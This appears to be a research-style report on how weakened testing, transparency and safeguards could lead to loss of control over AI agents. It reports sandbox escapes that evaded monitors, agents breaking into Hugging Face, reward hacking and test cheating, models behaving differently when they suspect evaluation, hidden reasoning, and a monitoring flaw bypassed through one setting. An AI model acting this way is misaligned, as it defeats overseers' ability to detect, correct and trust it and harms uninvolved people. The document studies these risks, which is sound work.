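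The 3.1% figure could be too low if Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test. It voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even if the figure is accurate, the model left a weak sandbox in about one scenario in 32. Better sandboxes should reduce that rate, though they can have flaws too. Outside testers saw the earlier Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability to read files beyond its environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

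The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control. By that standard, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is good news if it also holds outside the tests.

### Turning an adviser into an agent

Scientist AI would be safe because it lacks goals, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user could supply them with a short program. The program queries the system for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, sends back the result and queries again. Together, the program and the system pursue the goal, even though the system only answers questions.

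The same method works with a language model trained only to imitate human text. If the prompt describes someone with a goal, the model writes what such a person would probably write next, and a program can then carry out what the model wrote.

Carlsmith adds that several passive systems can together form an agent. To automate a chief executive's job, a company might use one system to propose plans, another to predict their effect on earnings, a third to judge whether they are legal and a fourth to divide them into tasks. The combined system would try to maximise profits even though none of its parts does so alone.

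The definitions disagree about what makes a system an agent. Carlsmith would count a system that can only answer questions as an agent if it makes plans to achieve an objective through its answers. Under the definition in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the same system would be much less of an agent because it has few ways to act.

Safety practices matter more because an adviser is easy to convert into an agent. A careful company could sell only an adviser, but the adviser could still become an agent if thieves copied the model or a customer connected it to the right tools. The paper lists security measures, guardrails and laws among the ways to keep Scientist AI from becoming an agent.

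### Losing control to competition

Some researchers think that people could lose control without any AI system setting out to take it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued this in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that leads to the same outcome regardless of who carries out each part. A simple example is the two firms that skip their safety tests because skipping has the higher payoff. Replacing either chief executive would change nothing, since the successor would face the same payoffs.

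In Critch's main scenario, companies automate their management step by step because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, faster than people can follow, and gradually use up resources that people need to survive. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, the companies' facilities are too widespread and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down.

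Here, competition keeps the process going despite obstacles, as a power-seeking agent does in Carlsmith's argument. If a government closes one company, others take over its business.

Wide delegation drives this scenario far more than safety erosion does. The harm could occur even if every company tested its AI managers thoroughly and protected them from theft, and every AI manager did exactly what its owners asked. Tests of one system at a time would find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from what all the companies do together. Safety erosion contributes mainly by reducing transparency, since a regulator who cannot see how the companies deal with one another will probably act too late.

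The scenario involves agents, since an AI system that runs a company pursues goals in the ordinary sense, but none of them needs to be misaligned. Carlsmith disagrees with Critch that researchers should concentrate on such interactions among many people and many AI systems, and would feel substantially better about the future if each system reliably did what its designers intended.

Reliable systems would help, because their owners could order them to stop. But this would leave a collective-action problem unsolved, because a company that stopped alone would lose its business to rivals, just as a firm that tests alone loses most of the market.

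### Giving up control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this concern from companies to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people lose the influence that being needed gave them, even if no AI system tries to take it from them.

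For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content. If most of the revenue came from a few AI companies instead, the government would have more reason to please those companies. Citizens could still vote, but they would find it harder to back up their votes with strikes or protests. According to the paper, losses of influence in one area also lead to losses in others. Companies with more economic power can influence politics and culture, which in turn shape the rules of the economy.

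Delegation is again the main cause, and good safety practices could even speed it up, because people hand over more work to systems that are reliable, secure and well tested. A series of embarrassing failures might slow delegation down.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to make the important decisions, the option of replacing the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Someone who hires an accountant, for example, can still take the books back. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore has to show that people would also lose these means of regaining control.

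Some of them may already be weakening inside AI companies. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee their own AI, including in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. If a company does this mainly to save its reviewers' time, it delegates more to AI and erodes its safety practices at the same time. It may also lose the expertise it would need to take the work back.

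### A fault without a goal

Stix and colleagues describe a route in which safety erosion matters more. They expect that economic and strategic pressure will push AI systems into increasingly important settings, with more tools and wider permissions. Unless governments and companies manage this carefully, society will probably reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", where AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

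Either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to the system's goals, could trigger loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because nobody can guarantee that a complex system will never malfunction.

Harm from AI systems can last because people depend on them, even if no system tries to prolong it. Suppose the hospitals, banks and power companies of a large region all use AI systems based on the same model, and a faulty update makes every system misread dates. Hospitals cancel operations, banks reject payments, and power stations shut down for maintenance they do not need. The systems do not resist when engineers switch them off. But the hospitals and banks have let go most of the staff who knew how to work without them, so too few people are left to do the work.

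Delegation creates the vulnerability in this example, but safety practices determine how often a fault occurs and how far it spreads. The company could have tested the update properly or released it to one hospital first. The customers could have kept manual procedures and enough trained staff. Stix and colleagues recommend similar measures, including thorough tests before deployment, close monitoring and emergency plans, to keep a vulnerable society from progressing to loss of control.

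They consider it highly unlikely that society could avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, partly because small risks accumulate. If the chance of a serious malfunction were 1% a year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40%. If better practices cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the 50-year chance would be about 5%. A malfunction might still happen eventually, but people would have much longer to reduce their dependence or improve their backups.

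A pure malfunction is more likely to cause a bounded loss of control than a strict one. Engineers can correct the dates and retrain the staff without an opponent, though people might die in the meantime. The harm would become permanent only if the first failure also destroyed the means of recovery, for example by starting a war.

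## Shortened testing and reduced transparency

An update that makes hospitals and banks misread dates causes damage because nobody found the fault in time. Two of the four channels of safety erosion, shortened testing and reduced transparency, make such faults more likely to go unnoticed. A company that shortens its tests learns less about what its model will do, and outsiders cannot check the model if the company publishes little, keeps investigators out or builds a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The harm comes from decisions that people then make without knowing enough, such as releasing the model or letting it pay invoices, rather than from any change to the model itself.

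### What tests can find before release

Some tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a server. Others check whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to talk it into helping with a crime. Alignment tests examine how a model behaves when testers give it an opportunity to deceive someone or exceed its instructions.

An agent needs many such tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers whether the model obeyed restrictions and warnings, deceived users when its search tool was broken, and looked for or answered messages from other agents. It also covers prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, ran their own alignment tests.

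Testers mostly find the problems they think to look for. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Running this test before the break-in might have given OpenAI a clear warning.

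Tests made for chatbots can also miss what an agent will do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may refuse to describe malware and still run a command that downloads it. The paper catalogues 40 safety benchmarks for agents and compares how four of them rank twelve models. The four rankings had little in common, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

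Some disagreement is natural, because the four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk. But it means a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others. A company with time for only one benchmark could get a reassuring result by luck, or by choosing a benchmark that favors its model.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and also described less thorough tests and fewer resources for reducing the risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 they sometimes had less than a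 week for their tests.

Some shortening of testing is reasonable. A company that releases an update every few weeks usually changes less each time than one that releases a new model once a year, and its testers can reuse their tools. The months testers spent on GPT-4 are therefore a poor standard for every later release.

Outside testers of Anthropic's models have worked to similar deadlines. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects figures from published reports, including some on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's American counterpart. CAISI spent part of its time on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

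| Model | Released | Tester | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |

Three models from one company don't establish a trend, and Anthropic also tests its models itself. Still, three working days leave little time to investigate an unexpected result. If testers notice on the last afternoon that a model sometimes hides a failed step, they cannot find out how often it does so or what triggers it, let alone check whether a fix has worked.

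### Why agents take longer to test

Rare dangerous behaviour takes longer to find in agents than in chatbots because agents' tasks take longer. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. Testers then need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each task takes five hours and they run 100 copies of the agent day and night, they need just over six days. In three days they would get through 1,400 tasks and have a one-in-four chance of missing the behaviour. With 100 copies of a chatbot that answers in 30 seconds, they could ask 3,000 questions in 15 minutes.

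METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days on site at OpenAI to investigate what the agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, but stayed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and the AI models they used cost roughly $400,000 (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

Some faults also appear only late in a long task. When an agent's working memory fills up, the software around it may summarise the earlier text and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite evidence that models' refusal rates shift by 30–70% once their working memory holds more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Short test runs can end before either problem appears.

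Agents can also distort a test by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking when the model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how the staff treated these attempts. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations.

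Cheating on a test is useful evidence about a model's behaviour, but only if testers notice it. A hurried tester who reads only the scores would overestimate the model's capabilities and miss its tendency to break the rules.

Giving outside testers more time before release would not solve everything, because they usually see only the finished model. Charnock and colleagues describe research in which signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, increased during training and could then disappear. Tests of the final model might therefore miss signs that were visible midway through training.

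Tests before release can also come too late, because developers increasingly use their most capable models internally, often before releasing them to the public. An agent that writes code for its developer can do damage while the safety team is still preparing tests, or during a test, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did.

### When a model suspects a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on the institute's alignment evaluation of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

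That number measures how often the model raised the possibility that the situation was not real. A model can do this and still act exactly as it would have otherwise. The suspicion can also be reasonable, since many test scenarios look artificial. But if suspicion improves a model's behaviour, even a large problem can almost disappear from the results.

Suppose an agent oversteps its authority in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, which it does in 96% of test scenarios. Testers would then see the behaviour in only 0.2% of scenarios (5% of the remaining 4%). With 300 scenarios, they would have a 55% chance of never seeing it. Running 1,500 scenarios would reduce that chance to 5%, but making the scenarios more realistic would help more. If the agent suspected a test only half the time, 300 scenarios would almost certainly expose the problem.

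Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. Its researchers applied interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to transcripts from an automated audit. A second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the audited model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

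cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures give neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might do something reckless because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Without knowing which, a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic's other results make Mythos 5.2 look too safe or too dangerous.

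During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

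Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model believed nothing in the test was real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less trust. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

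A capable model might escape detection even if it doesn't suspect a test. UK AISI tested three earlier Claude models for research sabotage and found none. But it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this.

Faster automated tests don't solve this problem. Charnock and colleagues mention Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model at Anthropic. The company's automated alignment evaluations found no severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. To catch such a model, testers need time to build believable scenarios, and a company can easily drop this work when a launch date is moved up.

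### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Developers sometimes withhold a model despite competitive pressure. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

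OpenAI gave up something customers wanted when it shelved the model, which was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult jobs without help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it ships a model to users.

GPT-6 Astra had come out less than four weeks earlier, with a perfect score on OpenAI's test for exceeding an authorised target. Its successor was worse at staying within its instructions. This weakens the argument that updates need only light testing because they change little. A company that had relied on Astra's result for the successor would have released the worse model.

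However, OpenAI had unusual reasons for caution. The decision followed a summer of reports about agents going rogue, including its own. Paying customers would also have noticed and disliked the two faults, so caution served sales as well as safety. And the faults appeared during testing. The episode is good evidence that a developer under competitive pressure can act on its test results, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested might still have been released.

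### What companies publish

Outsiders depend first on what developers choose to tell them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, largely using public material and a questionnaire. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Only five companies completed the questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and all but Alibaba received failing grades.

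Grades like these reflect both a company's safety work and how much it discloses, so a company that does careful work and keeps quiet about it may score as badly as one that does no work. That silence is still a problem in itself, because regulators and customers cannot tell the careful company from the careless one either. The reviewers also share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, which may make them stricter than others would be.

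Mistral replied that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a model and examine it. This is a form of transparency, and outside testers don't face a three-day limit. But the weights don't show what the company tested before release or which problems it already knew about.

Some disclosure is now a legal duty. Charnock and colleagues describe three sets of rules:

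- California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements.
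- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to having qualified independent evaluators test their models.

These rules make it harder for a company to hide a known problem, but they do less about problems it never looked for. A developer that spends two days on an assessment can summarise it truthfully for the state of California and still know very little about its model. Disclosure duties therefore work best alongside a minimum standard for the tests.

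### What outside investigators can see

Access for independent investigators improved in 2026, from a low starting point. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

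The companies still kept considerable control. Any of them could have silently left the project before agreeing to the publication of its private information, and they could redact whatever they liked. METR publicly noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes withheld unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

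OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it in June. Under this arrangement, an outside evaluator that finds a serious flaw needs the company's agreement to tell the public.

Investigators learn more when they work inside the company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The employee could change a single setting to make an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. No test of the model from outside would have revealed the flaw, because it was in the systems around the model.

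The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a company's monitoring changes too quickly for occasional visits to be enough.

They also explain why companies hesitate to invite outside scrutiny. Evaluators may see trade secrets, and courts can sometimes force the release of their findings. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. If participation is voluntary, a company that participates takes on risks that a rival can avoid by refusing. The same collective-action problem discourages firms from finishing their tests.

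Investigating an incident requires even more access. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this standard, and its investigators could not query the model involved.

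### Reasoning that people can follow

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, lets a monitor spot a bad plan before the agent carries it out. The monitor is usually another AI model, because agents write far too much for people to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has said such monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

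Testers rely on the same text. One use listed in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is finding out whether a model detects that it is being evaluated and behaves differently as a result. If the text stops reflecting what the model is doing, testers lose one of their best ways to tell when a good result is genuine.

A chain of thought can mislead in several ways. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing but produce words that don't reflect it. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can check for each separately. To look for hidden information, for example, they paraphrase the text and see whether the model does worse. If it does, the original wording carried information that a reader could not see.

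A model's written reasoning also matters less if the model can do hard work without it. UK AISI tested this by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Earlier models had solved only those that would take about six minutes. An agent that can solve a 40-minute problem this way could also plan to steal passwords without writing out its reasoning, although the mathematics test does not show that it would.

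OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought compared with previous models. Press reports attributed the decrease to a design called a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes text through its layers once for each token it writes, so it has to write out a long piece of reasoning and read it back as it goes. A looped model passes the text through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything. If one pass through 100 layers allows 100 steps of hidden computation, eight passes allow 800.

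OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra works this way, so the decline in readability is better established than its cause. A more capable model might write down less of its reasoning whatever its architecture, just as a good mathematician writes down fewer steps than a student.

Other developers report smaller changes. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, but says that its reasoning is still legible and that the model doesn't spontaneously try to obscure it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than an earlier Mythos model at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. In UK AISI's tests, recent models were also better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models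 would do it without instructions.

When an agent's reasoning is unreadable, monitors have to rely on its actions, which are also becoming harder to judge. UK AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

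In May 2026, UK AISI used interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight was likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

Unlike a missing report, this loss of transparency can happen without anyone wanting secrecy. Writing out every step in ordinary language is slow, so a developer that finds a way round it gets a faster or more capable model. The same change can make a system a better agent and make its reasoning harder to read. Davies and Bearman think that most leading developers value readable reasoning, but that each may hesitate to give up speed or capability for it without knowing that its competitors will too.

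They propose that developers regularly publish five indicators, including how easily a person can follow a model's reasoning and what share of harmful actions the monitor misses. They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found only one indicator fully disclosed, the benefit of reading a model's reasoning as well as watching its actions. Publication alone may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and still released the model after considerable criticism.

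Customers often see even less than the developer does. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic can return the full chain of thought to businesses that build on its models, while OpenAI provides only summaries as a deliberate safety measure. Developers have some good reasons to withhold the full text, since rivals could train their own models on it and it can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But a bank that wants to know why its agent moved money may have only a summary of the agent's reasoning.

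### Which flaws come to light

A flaw in a system that only answers questions usually becomes apparent after release. If a tax assistant applies last year's rules, some users will receive letters from the tax office and complain. If a system's safeguards are weak, people will find ways around them and often boast about it online. The harm can still be serious, especially if somebody gets help with a weapon before the developer notices. Better tests would prevent some of these accidents and some of this misuse, but the developer can still examine the record of the system's answers afterwards.

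Agents also have ordinary faults, and many are just as visible. For example, a company will soon notice if its agent has deleted the customer database. Recovering from an agent's mistakes is harder than recovering from a chatbot's, because a filter can block a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but a sent email cannot be unsent and some payments cannot be reversed.

The greater difference lies in flaws that are dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way under particular circumstances. Nothing looks wrong until those circumstances arise. An agent might respect every limit on its access for months because none of its tasks has required breaking one. Its owner would think it reliable and might therefore give it wider permissions. Even after the agent acts, people may not trace the damage back to it. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble in July to realise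 that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

Longer tests would expose only some dispositions. If an agent oversteps in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, testers will probably see it if they run 3,000 tasks but not if they stop after 300. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, even the longer test has only about a 3% chance of catching it, though an agent that does a million tasks a day would overstep about ten times a day. Shortening tests therefore matters most for the more common tendency. The developer's best chance of catching the rarer one is to spot an early case in real use, which depends on monitors that can follow what the agent is doing and on people who are free to investigate what they find.

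## Loosened safeguards

A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in a model still has to restrain the model or withhold it. Safeguards differ in whom they restrain.

User-facing safeguards limit what people can get from a model. A model can be trained to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. If someone gets around this training, a separate filter, called a classifier, can scan the conversation and block the answer. A developer can also ban an account or sell a powerful model only to approved customers.

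Model-facing safeguards limit what the model does, regardless of what its user wants. Monitors track an agent's actions, and permission limits keep it out of systems it does not need. Pause rules commit a company to stop training or releasing models until its protections are good enough. They can guard against misuse, for instance if a company promises to wait until its filters for weapons-related requests are ready. They also apply when the model itself is the danger and filtering users' requests would not help.

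A company can loosen one kind while it tightens the other, so the effect of each change depends on which kind it touched.

### A clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, which permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but does not itself weaken them.

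The requirements this clause could affect depend on two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In the 2025 version, these thresholds covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards only as research topics, so it had few firm requirements about runaway agents to relax. The clause matters more for misuse than for loss of control, although hacking and self-improvement are relevant to both.

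### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise from 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

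Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The company will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the catastrophic risks and its own precautions are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with a rival that has such a model and has not contained those risks.

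Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

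Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- No company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes security that would stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

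Anthropic could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Even so, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Both the old promise and its replacement were voluntary, and Anthropic had revised the replacement four times by 8 July.

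The change left Anthropic's user-facing safeguards largely intact. The company promises to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, regardless of what its rivals do. Its plans for monitoring its own models are less firm. It aims to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, but it describes such goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It does require itself to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering any internal models that do large-scale research on their own.

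### When acting alone helps

The argument that one company's restraint achieves little is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a criminal needs only one capable model with weak filters. Legitimate customers can also change suppliers. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut its use of them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

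An agent that escapes its operators' control is dangerous whichever company runs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each run agents with a 1% yearly chance of causing a serious loss of control. If one company pauses and the others continue as before, the combined yearly chance falls from about 3% to about 2%.

That benefit would shrink if the rivals sped up in response, or if customers moved to a company with worse agents. The racing models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give some reason to doubt that rivals would speed up, but neither includes the safety research and political influence that Anthropic fears it would lose.

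Anthropic kept its promise on filters unconditional but made its promise to pause conditional, even though acting alone achieves less with filters than with a pause. This is probably because the company found the burden of its filters acceptable, whereas a long pause could make it lose the race.

### What outside reviewers concluded

Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated from their pause pledges, according to the seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was "demonstrably unsafe". The documents from Anthropic and OpenAI do not say this. Both companies reserve the right to continue under weaker conditions than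 they once accepted, and both promise to explain publicly if they do.

The reviewers used evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Each graded the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a B- for current harms, which includes how well safeguards withstand attack, but a D+ for existential safety, which includes monitoring and control of models inside the company. OpenAI also received a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed.

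These grades partly reflect what the Future of Life Institute wants companies to do. The institute describes the index as a way to counter competitive incentives with reputational pressure. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A careful company could lose marks for disagreeing with such a ban. The retreat from pause pledges is better established than the grades, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, because anyone can check it in the companies' own publications.

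The reviewers also credited some companies with tightening their rules. Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover misalignment and internal deployment (a developer's own use of its models). Meta added provisions on loss of control. Both changes concern the model's behaviour, so model-facing safeguards have not weakened uniformly.

The most striking case of tightened safeguards involved limits on who could use a model. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, even though it could have sold the model widely, and in June released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company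 to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

### Models without safeguards inside the company

Restrictions on customers do not affect the copies of a model that its developer runs internally. At a briefing in Washington in September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned that companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this may have contributed to some of the year's incidents but did not point to a specific case.

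The companies have confirmed part of the claim. OpenAI acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic acknowledged that when its Claude models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

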